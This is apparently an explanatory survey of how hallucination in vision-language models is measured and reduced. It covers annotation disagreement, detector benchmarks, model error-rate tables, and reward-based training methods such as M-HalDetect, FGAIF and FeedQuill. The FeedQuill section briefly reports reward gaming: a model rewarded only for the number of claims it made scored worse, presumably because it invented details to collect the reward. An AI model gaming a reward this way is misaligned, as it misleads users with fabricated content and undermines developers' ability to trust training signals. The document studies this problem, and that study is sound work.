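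Three annotators marked each answer, with instructions to mark only the fewest characters that had to be changed or deleted to make it correct. They were to leave expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" unmarked, and to mark the statement that followed only if the image did not support it.

People still chose very different boundaries. In one published example, the question, in French, is what the black sheep is doing, and the model replies that it is grazing with its head bent towards the grass. All three annotators labelled this as an invention, but one marked four separate phrases, another marked two longer passages, and the third marked the entire answer. The IoU calculated from any two annotators' marks is between 0.54 and 0.66.

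The annotators often disagreed about whether an answer contained any hallucination. The researchers measured their agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.41 for the random sample, 0.46 for the answers that Gemma 3 had selected and 0.57 for the human-written ones. These values correspond to two annotators disagreeing in about 30%, 27% and 22% of cases. The annotators also missed some of the mistakes that the human writers had made deliberately.

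For the models' answers, the average IoU between two annotators ranged from 0.35 in English to 0.43 in Italian and Chinese. For the selected answers, it fell from 0.42 to 0.31 when a match also required the same type of error, partly because annotators often confused inventions with mischaracterizations.

Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, examined these disagreements and found that, depending on the language, 80% to 86% of the marked characters had been marked by only one of the three annotators. Annotators differed on whether to include correct details attached to a wrong statement. Another difficulty was knowledge that the image supports only indirectly. For example, a model might correctly work out where a photograph was taken, but annotators would mark the place name because no sign in the picture confirmed it.

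### What 27 teams achieved

SHEEP was the basis for SHROOM-Visions, a competition that ran from May to July 2026. According to *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 27 teams made 623 submissions. Each system received an image, a question and an answer, and gave every character in the answer a probability of being hallucinated. The organizers used three measures:

- **Overlap** is the character-level IoU. A character belongs to the reference if at least one annotator marked it.
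- **Correlation** is the rank correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character.
- **Labelled correlation** is calculated separately for each type of error, so a system also has to name the type correctly.

The best results, averaged over the four languages, were 0.51 for overlap, 0.58 for correlation and 0.46 for labelled correlation. The first two figures appear to combine the scores of the best system in each language. The system by Ehsan and colleagues, which had the highest correlations in French, Italian and Chinese, averaged 0.49 for overlap and 0.57 for correlation.

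Some of that credit comes from answers in which annotators marked no errors, where a system scores 1 if it also marks nothing. A baseline that never marked anything therefore had an overlap of 0.16 in English and 0.26 in Chinese. The competing systems also left too many answers unmarked, 31% to 46% depending on the language, whereas annotators left only 16% to 26% unmarked.

The definition of overlap favors systems that mark more text. Most characters in the reference text were marked by only one annotator, so a system that found exactly the characters marked by at least two would cover just 14% to 20% of it. Ehsan and colleagues therefore had five vision-language models mark each answer and kept every character that at least two of them marked. When they required three votes instead, the average overlap on the competition's test set fell from 0.49 to 0.46.

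Their committee also reproduced some of the annotators' uncertainty. On answers held back from training, when none of the five models marked a character, an average of 0.11 of the three annotators had marked it. That average rose with each additional vote, reaching 2.07 when all five models marked the character. A tool could use these vote counts to show readers which marks are doubtful.

Two models can have similar overlap scores but mark answers very differently. In *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026) compared a large model, which they only prompted, and a smaller one, which they trained for the task. On 50 development answers, their overlap scores were almost the same, at 0.513 and 0.509. On the test set, the large model marked 83% of the answers, with 1.4 spans per answer, and almost always gave full confidence. The small model marked 68%, with 2.4 spans per answer,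 and nearly always gave the lowest confidence allowed. Combined, the two models scored only 0.315 for overlap on the test set. The 50 development answers were too few for a reliable estimate, and none was written by a person.

The organizers warn against reading much into the ranking. They repeatedly resampled the test answers and recalculated each team's position. TÜRKSAT, the leading team in English, had an average rank of 2.9 for labelled correlation, but ranged from first to tenth in the middle 95% of the samples.

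However, these intervals look too wide for a test set of this size. The baseline's overlap of 0.155 in English is the share of the 1,201 answers in which annotators marked nothing. If the answers are independent, resampling all 1,201 should give a value between about 0.135 and 0.175 in 95% of cases. The overview reports an interval from 0.07 to 0.25, about what a sample of 65 answers would give. The organizers may have drawn smaller samples, or resampled in a way that the overview does not describe. If so, the order of the teams is more stable than the published intervals suggest, although the narrow gaps between neighboring teams would still call for caution.

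The ranking also depended on which answers the organizers used. SHEEP was partly meant to test whether human-written errors could replace model errors, which go out of date as new models appear. An early test in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* was encouraging. Ten vision-language models acted as detectors, and their scores on human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers at 0.71 to 0.92.

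The competition gave a more mixed result. The rank correlation between the teams' positions on human-written answers and on randomly chosen model answers was 0.91 for overlap in Italian, but only 0.58 for labelled correlation in Chinese. With the answers Gemma 3 selected instead of the random ones, it was always at least 0.86. Human-written errors therefore seem to be a fair substitute for answers chosen because they probably contain errors, but a less reliable one for models' ordinary answers to the same questions.

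### Word labels made by two models

HalluWord avoids much of the disagreement over boundaries by labelling whole words and using short answers. Shi and colleagues gave the same 1,500 image-question pairs to six small vision-language models, which produced the 9,000 test answers. Half the images are AI-generated. A larger set of answers to other questions is available for training.

Most of the labelling was automatic. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol first checked the questions' reference answers for ambiguity. GPT-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude 5.0 Opus then separately listed the hallucinated words in each answer, using the image and the reference answer. The two lists matched exactly for 83.3% of the answers in the whole collection, and the researchers kept those labels. For another 8.2%, the lists partly overlapped, so the researchers kept the words that appeared on both and had people review the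 other words. People also reviewed the remaining 8.4%, where the lists had no words in common.

The 83.3% agreement figure overstates how certain the labels are, because more than half of the answers contain no hallucinated words and two empty lists count as complete agreement. Agreement was probably lower on the answers that do contain errors. Shi and colleagues also had people audit 300 answers in which the two models' marks overlapped. The audit found five questions that were unsuitable for word-level labels, but the researchers do not report how many individual words were mislabelled. Human reviewers would normally not have seen an error that both models missed.

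Only 8.5% of the words in the test answers are hallucinated. A detector that marked nothing would still classify 91.5% of the words correctly, so Shi and colleagues use F1 as their main measure. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The first column of results is the average over answers from five of the six models. The second is for answers from Qwen3.5-4B, whose labels the researchers withheld when they trained detectors.

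| Detector | Five main models | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the word when the model wrote it | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| HalluScope-8B | 41.7 | 35.4 |
| Best probe, trained separately for each model | 57.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 57.6 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 62.2 | 55.8 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, prompted | 69.4 | 63.9 |
| OmniDetect-27B | 70.1 | 64.5 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, prompted | 70.5 | 65.8 |

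A detector that marked every word as hallucinated would score about 16, so a word's probability is only a weak sign of whether it is hallucinated. Lee and colleagues found the same for hallucinated objects in captions. A model can assign high probability to an invented detail and low probability to the wording of a correct one.

Probes do much better, but a probe normally works only with the model whose internal states it was trained on. Shi and colleagues tried to get around this with a method called OmniProbe. They ran the same answers through two models, matched the internal states word by word and fitted a linear map from one model's states to the other's. They could then apply a probe trained on LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3.5-4B without any labels for that model's answers. The probe scored 47.8 on Qwen3.5-4B, well below its 67.7 on LLaVA-1.5.

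OmniDetect needs no access to the model that wrote the answer. It is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the researchers trained to give each word a probability of being hallucinated. In a second stage, they trained it to imitate a copy of itself that was given the reference answer. Together, the two stages raised the average from 57.6 to 70.1, about the same as GPT-6.1-sol. OmniDetect reached 74.2 when it was also given the reference answer during the test, so its predictions differ from many of the labels even when it has the correct answer.

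HalluScope-8B's low score is another reason to be careful when comparing results across benchmarks. *HalluScope* reports that its detector scored 64.0 on MHALO for partial matches between spans and 57.6 on a stricter measure of overlap, the best of the detectors compared. On HalluWord it scored 41.7, behind a larger model without special training. The two benchmarks use different metrics and different rules for where a span starts and ends. A detector that learned to mark phrases will lose points when the labels mark single words.

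Detectors found some kinds of error much more easily than others. OmniDetect scored about 80 on questions about counting or text in the image, but 59 on questions about size and 60 on shape. The committee by Ehsan and colleagues also had its best overlap on misread text and miscounted objects. Errors of these two kinds usually lie in one obvious word, such as "three", while an invented event can spread over a whole sentence, so people can disagree about where the error starts and ends.

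GPT-6.1-sol scores highest in the table, but it also helped write the labels. The labels may omit the kinds of errors it tends to miss, especially if Claude missed them too. Its score would not drop for missing those errors again, while a detector that caught them would be marked as giving false positives. The way GPT-6.1-sol chooses which word to mark could also favor it. It had more influence on the labels than Claude because it also checked the reference answers.

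The results limit how large this advantage could be but do not measure it. Gemini-3.8-Flash, which did not help with the labels, was only 1.1 points behind GPT-6.1-sol on answers from the five main models and 2.0 behind on those from Qwen3.5-4B. On GLM-4.6V-Flash's answers, Gemini was 1.9 points ahead. If the two are equally good at finding errors, the advantage is a point or two. If Gemini is the better detector, the advantage could be larger. GPT-6.1-sol scored only 70.5 against labels it had helped to create, so it was not simply repeating them. It worked without the reference answer and with a different prompt.

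OmniDetect and GPT-6.1-sol both scored lower on Qwen3.5-4B's answers, by 5.6 and 4.7 points respectively. OmniDetect had not trained on labelled answers from that model, so unfamiliar errors could explain some of its drop. But GPT-6.1-sol dropped nearly as much, and it had no training for this test on labels from any of the six models. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to errors in Qwen3.5-4B's answers being harder to locate, rather than to OmniDetect failing to generalize.

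Shi and colleagues could test GPT-6.1-sol's advantage with data they already have. They could compare it with Gemini on only the answers people reviewed, or score both against the words Claude alone listed. It would also help to measure Claude's performance as a detector. If both labellers beat Gemini by a similar margin, shared habits in the labels would be a plausible explanation.

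## What do the scores show about current models?

Jing and colleagues used FaithScore to compare six open models from 2023, then added GPT-4V and Gemini. Their main test set, LLaVA-1k, pairs each photograph with a request for a detailed description, a conversational question and a question that requires reasoning. They also tested the open models on writing short captions for 1,000 photographs (MSCOCO-Cap) and on LRV-Instruction, an existing collection of instructions about images.

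| Model | LLaVA-1k, claims | LLaVA-1k, sub-sentences | MSCOCO-Cap, claims | LRV-Instruction, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4V | 0.88 | not given | not given | not given |
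| Gemini | 0.89 | not given | not given | not given |

About 47% of Multimodal-GPT's claims on LLaVA-1k failed the check, compared with 14% of LLaVA-1.5's and 11% of Gemini's. LLaVA-1.5 was also the verifier, so its rank just behind the two commercial models is the least trustworthy result in the table.

The kind of prompt made little difference to the scores. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on all three kinds, and even mPLUG-Owl, whose scores varied most, stayed between 0.70 and 0.72. FaithScore leaves out the analytical text that makes up most of an answer to a reasoning question, so these results don't show that the models reason as reliably as they describe.

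The number of objects in an answer mattered much more. InstructBLIP scored 0.895 when its answer mentioned one object and 0.662 when it mentioned ten. Part of that drop occurs because invented objects count towards the total, so hallucinating moves an answer towards the ten-object group. Photographs with ten things to mention are probably also harder for both the model and the verifier.

Jing and colleagues suggest that long answers lowered Multimodal-GPT's score, since it wrote the longest, and that mPLUG-Owl may hallucinate less because it tends to write short ones. But mPLUG-Owl ranked fourth of the six open models when scored by claims, so length can't be the main difference between the models. LLaVA-1.5 led in most of the five categories of claims.

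### How mPLUG-Owl can rank both fourth and second

mPLUG-Owl moves up to second place when models are scored by sub-sentence, probably because its errors cluster in the same sub-sentences. In the answers that people annotated, a descriptive sub-sentence contained about two claims. If this holds for every model and errors fall at random, a model with 84% of its claims true, like LLaVA, should have about 70% (0.84 × 0.84) of its sub-sentences free of errors, which matches the figure Jing and colleagues report. The same calculation gives 51% for mPLUG-Owl, but they report 73%.

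mPLUG-Owl scores 0.73 on sub-sentences and 0.72 on claims, so when it gets one thing wrong in a sub-sentence, it must usually get the rest wrong too. An invented object could have this effect, because everything the model says about the object is also false. If every sub-sentence had the same number of claims, the sub-sentence score could at most equal the claim score. It is slightly higher, so the faulty sub-sentences must contain more claims on average than the sound ones.

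The leaderboard on the code page swaps the sub-sentence figures for LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. With that change, both scores rank the six models in the same order, so they may disagree less than they appear to.

The two scores also disagree about short captions. All six models scored higher by claims on MSCOCO-Cap than on LLaVA-1k, but three scored lower by sub-sentences, including mPLUG-Owl, which fell from 0.73 to 0.64. A short caption may consist of a single sub-sentence with several claims, so one error makes the whole caption count as wrong in the sub-sentence score.

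### Newer small models in HalluWord

HalluWord, a collection of answers labelled word by word that Shi and colleagues released in November 2026, provides more recent figures. The table shows how often six small models hallucinated on its 1,500 test questions. The last column covers the other questions, which the researchers set aside for training and tuning detectors.

| Model | Test answers with a hallucinated word | Hallucinated words in test answers | Other answers with a hallucinated word |
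|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.3% | 15.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.5% | 10.0% | 47.4% |
| InternVL2-4B | 64.9% | 8.0% | 47.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 52.1% | 6.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 7.1% | 34.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 41.7% | 6.4% | 27.6% |

LLaVA-1.5 was the best open model in FaithScore's comparison but is the worst here. Newer versions within the same model family did better. The rate of faulty answers fell from 65% for InternVL2-4B to 52% for InternVL3.5-4B, which is the same size, and from 66% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 47% for the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B. All the models answered the same questions, so this is good evidence that small models have improved.

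The share of faulty answers and the share of faulty words give different impressions because answers differ in length. If a user asks what color a red jacket is and one model replies "Green" while another replies "The man in the picture is wearing a green jacket", both answers are wrong, but 100% of the words are wrong in the first and 10% in the second. A model that replies in full sentences therefore gets a lower share of faulty words without being right more often.

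Short answers probably explain much of LLaVA-1.5's high rate of hallucinated words. That rate is almost twice InternVL2-4B's, but LLaVA-1.5's rate of faulty answers is only a tenth higher. According to the totals that Shi and colleagues report, a faulty test answer contains about 1.45 hallucinated words on average. If that average held for each model, LLaVA-1.5's answers would be between six and seven words long and InternVL2-4B's nearly twelve. Qwen3.5-4B has fewer faulty answers than InternVL3.5-4B but a larger share of hallucinated words.

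Neither rate is a claim-level score. "Green" contains one claim, and the longer answer contains several, most of them true. A FaithScore would usually fall between the two rates, but calculating it requires dividing the answers into claims.

The rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because the test questions are unusually hard. Across the six models, 57% of the test answers contain a hallucinated word, compared with 41% of the other answers. The test questions are harder within every source dataset. On CV-Bench, for example, the models hallucinated in 68% of the test answers and 31% of the others. The mix of sources doesn't explain the gap, because if the other questions came from the five sources in the same proportions as the test questions, their rate would still be only about 39%. AI-generated images made little difference, with rates of 58% on those images and 56% on the rest.

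Shi and colleagues also generated each model's answers with some randomness and kept only one answer per question. Always using the most probable word might lead to fewer mistakes. The models are also small (the five of six whose names give their sizes have three to seven billion parameters), so their error rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

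### Which kinds of content go wrong?

*What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests captions separately for each kind of content. Its benchmark, CAPability, has nearly 11,000 images and videos, about 1,000 for each kind. Each item has one annotated detail, such as the number of chairs in a photograph. GPT-4 Turbo checks whether a model's caption gets that detail right, gets it wrong or leaves it out.

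Precision is the share of correct captions among those that mention the detail, and recall is the share of correct captions among all captions. The table gives GPT-4o's results for images.

| Kind of detail | Captions that mention it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 88% | 96% | 85% |
| Text in the image | 89% | 94% | 83% |
| Spatial relation | 62% | 90% | 56% |
| Style | 100% | 90% | 90% |
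| Object color | 74% | 88% | 65% |
| Object category | 96% | 87% | 84% |
| Name of a person or character | 35% | 80% | 28% |
| Number of objects | 45% | 67% | 30% |
| Camera angle | 100% | 67% | 67% |

When GPT-4o stated a number, it was wrong about a third of the time, and it left the number out of more than half of its captions. It also often omitted spatial relations, but was usually right when it gave them. FaithScore would penalize the wrong numbers but not the missing relations.

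The six other large models in the comparison were also weak at counting, with precision between 67% and 79%. On videos, camera movement was hardest for every large model, and none was right more than 36% of the time. There are seven kinds of movement to choose from, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

A model's caution in naming people or characters affects both its precision and its recall. Gemini 1.5 Pro named the person or character in 68% of its captions, nearly twice as often as GPT-4o, but was right in only 54% of those cases. Its recall was higher, at 37% against 28%. The more cautious GPT-4o would score better on precision, but a reader who wants as many correct names as possible might prefer Gemini.

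Liu and colleagues also turned the annotations into direct questions. On average, GPT-4o's captions omitted or misstated 31% of the details that the model gave correctly when asked. For the number of objects, the figure was 55%. Many gaps in a caption therefore don't mean that the model can't see the detail.

CAPability's precision is not a hallucination rate, however, because it misses invented objects, as CapProbe does. The choice of details may also favor some of the models. For objects and actions, the researchers combined lists generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max, then drew one item at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first overall and GPT-4o tied for second, perhaps partly because the test asked about things they tend to mention.

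OmniHallu's benchmark doesn't show which kinds of error are most common, because Yang and colleagues fixed the mix in advance at 35% object errors, 25% attribute errors, 25% event errors and 15% relation errors. They report a hallucination rate of 39.2% for text written about images, video and audio, 48.1% for media generated from text, and 42.8% for the two combined.

Yang and colleagues don't specify whether these are shares of samples or of claims, but the combined figure fits samples better. Text about other media makes up 60% of the samples. Weighting the two rates by number of samples gives 42.8%, whereas weighting them by the approximate number of claims gives about 42.4%. Their definition also suggests samples, because one unsupported claim is enough to make an output hallucinated. With about 4.5 claims per text, a sample rate of 39.2% could correspond to a claim rate of only 9% if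 each faulty text contained one false claim. In either case, the rates depend on which samples the researchers chose, because they built the collection to test detectors.

Relation errors were the hardest to detect, so automatic counts may make them look rarer than they are.

### Detailed captions from larger models

DeCapBench, the caption benchmark that Ye and colleagues built around DCScore, compares somewhat larger models, though only up to 2024. It uses 400 images with very detailed human-written descriptions, and its scores run from 0 to 100.

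| Model | DeCapBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4 |
| InternVL2-26B | 49.6 |
| GPT-4V | 48.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 45.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.5 |
| Cambrian-34B | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.5 |

The highest score in the paper, 55.7, belongs to FeedQuill-7B, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B that Ye and colleagues trained with feedback on individual claims.

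Cambrian-34B scored lower than two models with seven or eight billion parameters, so size alone evidently doesn't determine the score. DCScore combines precision and recall, so GPT-4o's score of 53 doesn't mean that 47% of its statements were false. A caption could score 53 with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.38, or with 0.53 for both. Ye and colleagues publish only the combined score for these models, so their hallucination rates are unknown.

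### Conversations instead of single answers

People often ask several questions about the same picture. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in such conversations with a method called CEDI. GPT-4o invents a situation and a goal for each image, such as a visually impaired visitor trying to find the restroom in a restaurant. It then questions the model being tested over several turns, guided by a scene graph of the image's contents.

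Some of the questions are ordinary or follow up on earlier answers. Others ask about something plausible but absent, or have a false premise, such as a question about what a man is using to eat his cake when there is no man.

People marked the hallucinations by hand for part of the test. They found one in 18% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentences in captions and 38% in CEDI's conversations. For the newer InternVL3-8B, the shares were 15% and 27%. CEDI's conversations ran to more than 20 sentences, which makes it less striking that every one of them, with either model, contained at least one hallucination.

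Conversation by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the questioner imitated sample conversations instead of using CEDI's structured procedure, InternVL3-8B hallucinated in only 6% of its sentences, fewer than in its captions. The same model can have a sentence-level rate of 6%, 15% or 27%, depending on how the questions are asked.

The trick questions aren't the whole explanation either. When Li and colleagues (a different group from POPE's) removed them, the share of mentioned objects that CHAIR counted as hallucinated fell only from 48.6% to 45.2%, still far above the 29.1% for captions. The models also tended to repeat and extend their earlier answers, including the mistakes. When they could see the conversation so far, the share of hallucinated objects rose from about 26% to between 30% and 32% in the first third of the conversation, then levelled off. Without that history, it stayed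 between 21% and 25% after the opening turns.

Of the errors people marked, 62% were invented objects, 20% wrong attributes and 15% wrong relations. Saito and colleagues had found that wrong attributes were the most common error in many models' captions. The two results may be compatible, because questions about absent objects invite a model to invent objects. Many of the wrong attributes appeared when a follow-up question led a model to change a correct answer.

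The study also includes GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026. The study's main score is graph edit distance, which measures how much a graph of everything the model said must be changed to match the graph of the image, so lower is better. The table gives this score for six of the seven models on the MSCOCO images, along with coverage, the share of annotated objects that a model mentioned.

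| Model | Graph edit distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 34.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 69.0 | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.6 | 37.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1 | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130.8 | 35.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 144.3 | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini had a worse distance than GPT-4o but slightly better coverage, and the same was true on images from two other collections. This doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 mini hallucinates more often, because the distance is a total rather than a rate and includes omissions as well as inventions. If every edit counts as one, an added detail lowers the distance by one if it matches the annotations and raises it by one if it doesn't. A longer answer therefore improves the score only if more than half of the added details match, and correct details can fail to match because annotations never list everything in a picture.

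Human checks only modestly support the distance. On four other models, its hallucination component correlated at 0.22 to 0.33 with the number of hallucinations people found. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have favored it. Comparing a "mini" model from 2026 with a full-size one from 2024 is also a poor test of whether newer models hallucinate less.

Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. As they grew, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 hallucinated about as much or slightly less, but Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated more, and its results on several measures were worst at 32 billion parameters. A possible reason is that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL describe more without becoming more accurate, so they make more mistakes in total. CAPability found that going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the model's recall from 48.1% to 53.4% but hardly changed its average precision, which rose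 from 75.5% to 75.9%.

### The strongest models of 2026

None of these tests gives a claim-level score for a full-size commercial model from late 2026. HalluWord includes GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, but only to detect other models' errors. HalluWord and the CEDI study both cite FaithScore but measure hallucination in other ways. Researchers have continued to use FaithScore to evaluate training methods, as in *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025).

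The nearest figures for stronger models come from tests of their captions. Saito and colleagues found hallucinations in 6.5% of GPT-5's caption sentences, and CapProbe reports error rates of 6% to 7% for captions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These numbers suggest that the best models get most visible details right, but neither measures the share of claims that are wrong. A sentence with an error usually contains some true claims too, so the share of GPT-5's claims that are wrong is probably below 6.5%. CapProbe's figures leave out most invented details.

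### Why the scores don't form one line

Several of these tests include LLaVA-1.5, so comparing its scores can show how much an error rate depends on the test. The CEDI and HalluWord figures are for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Test | What the rate counts | LLaVA-1.5's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| FaithScore, MSCOCO-Cap | false claims | 6% |
| FaithScore, LLaVA-1k | false claims | 14% |
| HalluWord, test questions | hallucinated words | 16% |
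| CEDI study, captions | sentences with a hallucination | 18% |
| FaithScore, LRV-Instruction | false claims | 21% |
| FaithScore, LLaVA-1k | sub-sentences with a hallucination | 23% |
| CEDI study, conversations | sentences with a hallucination | 38% |
| HalluWord, other questions | answers with a hallucinated word | 57% |
| HalluWord, test questions | answers with a hallucinated word | 71% |
| CEDI study, captions | whole captions with a hallucination | 81% |

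The scores vary partly because the studies count errors in different units. In the CEDI study, the same captions have an error rate of 18% by sentence and 81% by caption. The choice of questions also contributes. The three claim-level FaithScore results range from 6% to 21%, even though they use the same unit and verifier. The tests also use different judges. LLaVA-1.5 checked its own claims for FaithScore, people marked the captions and conversations, and two commercial models produced most of HalluWord's labels.

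HalluWord tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3.5-4B on the same questions and found hallucination rates of 71% and 47%, respectively. Comparing LLaVA-1.5's 6% from 2023 with Qwen3.5-4B's 47% from 2026 would wrongly suggest that hallucination had increased nearly eightfold, because the 6% came from a different test.

A model that appears in two tests can't be used to convert scores between them, because a conversion factor that fits one model may not fit another. GPT-4V scored only 0.02 higher than LLaVA-1.5 on FaithScore, but about twice as high on DeCapBench, 48.5 against 24.5, because DeCapBench also rewards coverage.

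To measure progress, researchers need old and new models to answer the same questions about the same images, and they need to score the answers with the same decomposer and verifier. If the verifier is too weak for the newer models, researchers can replace it, but then they have to score the old answers again. If they saved only the scores and not the answers, they have to run the old models again, which may be impossible for a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn.

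## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

Developers can use the verdicts behind a faithfulness score to improve a model's answers. The simplest method, which leaves the model unchanged, is to have it write several answers to the same request and keep the one with the best score. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for each answer, or for each part of one, and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded text more probable. In preference training, the algorithm uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

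Claim-level verdicts can be used for training in two ways. The first is to penalize parts of an answer separately, such as the two halves of "A man in a green jacket stands beside a bicycle, and a dog is asleep under the bench". The second is to compare whole answers. If one answer gets eight of nine claims right and another gets six, the two form a preference pair, with the first preferred. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) uses preference pairs and gives more weight to severe errors. It reports that hallucination fell by 36.1% on the AMBER benchmark and by 76.3% on Object HalBench.

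### M-HalDetect: the best of 64 answers

Gunjal and colleagues used their 16,000 labelled descriptions to build a reward model, which scores text for training or selection. They replaced the last layer of a copy of InstructBLIP with a classifier and trained the model to label each sentence as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. It labelled 71.4% of sentences correctly.

They then had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People marked the false words in descriptions of 50 images. The share of false words, not counting analysis, fell from 29% to 13%, a reduction of 55%. When the researchers kept the lowest-scoring description instead, the share rose to 47%.

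Writing 64 answers to every request is too slow for most uses, so the researchers also trained InstructBLIP directly. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which normally compares two whole answers, to learn from labelled segments of a single answer. For a segment *y* that follows the image and earlier text *x*, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

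Here *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the model being trained gives the segment, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the original model's probability, *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls when accurate segments become more probable than they were and inaccurate ones become less probable. Training with this loss reduced the share of false words to 17%, a drop of 41%.

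The benefit disappeared when Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as inaccurate too. InstructBLIP's descriptions often end with a sentence of analysis, and they suspect that discouraging these sentences made the model keep writing after it had run out of things to describe. They also noticed that training had made the descriptions slightly more generic, which their measure of false words would not penalize.

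### FGAIF: a penalty for each sub-sentence

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, replaced the human labels with a procedure much like FaithScore's, which they had helped to develop. ChatGPT is again the decomposer and LLaVA-1.5 the verifier. Three reward models, one each for claims about objects, attributes and relations, learn to predict which sub-sentences contain an error. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then trains a version of LLaVA-7B with this reward at the end of each sub-sentence *i*:

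$$R_i = -\left(w_o h_i^o + w_a h_i^a + w_r h_i^r\right)$$

The three *h* terms are the reward models' outputs for hallucinated objects, attributes and relations, and the weights *w* set how much each kind counts. The green jacket would add an attribute penalty, and the bench would add an object penalty and probably a relation penalty for the dog under it.

| Version | FaithScore | Captions with an absent object (CHAIR) | POPE, F1 | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
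|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.1 | 7.0% | 81.0 | 67% |
| One general reward model | 89.5 | 7.0% | 81.4 | 60% |
| Three reward models (FGAIF) | 91.2 | 6.2% | 83.4 | 36% |

On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about common points of failure, the number of answers containing hallucinations fell from about 64 to 35. FaithScore rose by only 2.1 points, even though the reward came from nearly the same procedure as FaithScore itself. Removing the object reward model raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate to 56%, while removing either of the other reward models raised it to about 45%.

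The reward consists entirely of penalties, so nothing in it encourages the model to mention more. FGAIF's answers averaged 60 in length, compared with 216 for the original LLaVA-7B, but Jing and Du don't give the length just before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much that stage shortened the answers. InstructBLIP had a FaithScore of 93.6, higher than FGAIF's, with answers that averaged only 46 in length. Jing and Du suggest that its short answers helped, because FaithScore and CHAIR measure only precision.

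### FeedQuill: rewarding accuracy and detail

Ye and colleagues designed their training method, FeedQuill, to avoid favoring short answers. A language model divides each candidate answer into small claims, and several open vision-language models check them. One set of preference pairs favors the answer with the larger share of correct claims. A second set favors the answer with more claims, whether or not they are true. Each set trains its own reward model, and PPO uses the sum of the two rewards.

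The researchers tested the rewards separately on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, using their own DeCapBench and LLaVA-W, a test of general conversation about images.

| Reward | DeCapBench, 7B | LLaVA-W, 7B | DeCapBench, 13B | LLaVA-W, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 65.3 | 25.6 | 72.8 |
| Share of correct claims | 25.2 | 67.3 | 26.2 | 74.3 |
| Number of claims | 10.0 | 46.2 | 15.1 | 56.9 |
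| Both | 34.5 | 76.0 | 37.7 | 78.3 |

Rewarding precision and quantity together raised the DeCapBench score by at least ten points. Rewarding precision alone barely helped, and rewarding quantity alone did serious harm, presumably because the model could earn the reward by inventing details.

The paper's main result is a 40.5% relative reduction in hallucination on mmHal-V, a version of MMHal-Bench. This figure matches the increase in LLaVA-1.5-7B's quality score from 1.85 to 2.60, so it doesn't mean that 40.5% fewer answers contained a hallucination. The other four models tested improved less, by 5% to 27%. The smallest gain was for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which scored highest on most of the other benchmarks before training.

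FeedQuill's advantage over other preference data depends on the test. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset, gave an mmHal-V score of 2.59, almost the same as training on FeedQuill. FeedQuill had a clearer lead on DeCapBench, with 34.5 against 28.2. It also resulted in fewer captions that mentioned an object not in the image, 5.1% against 8.5% as measured by CHAIR.

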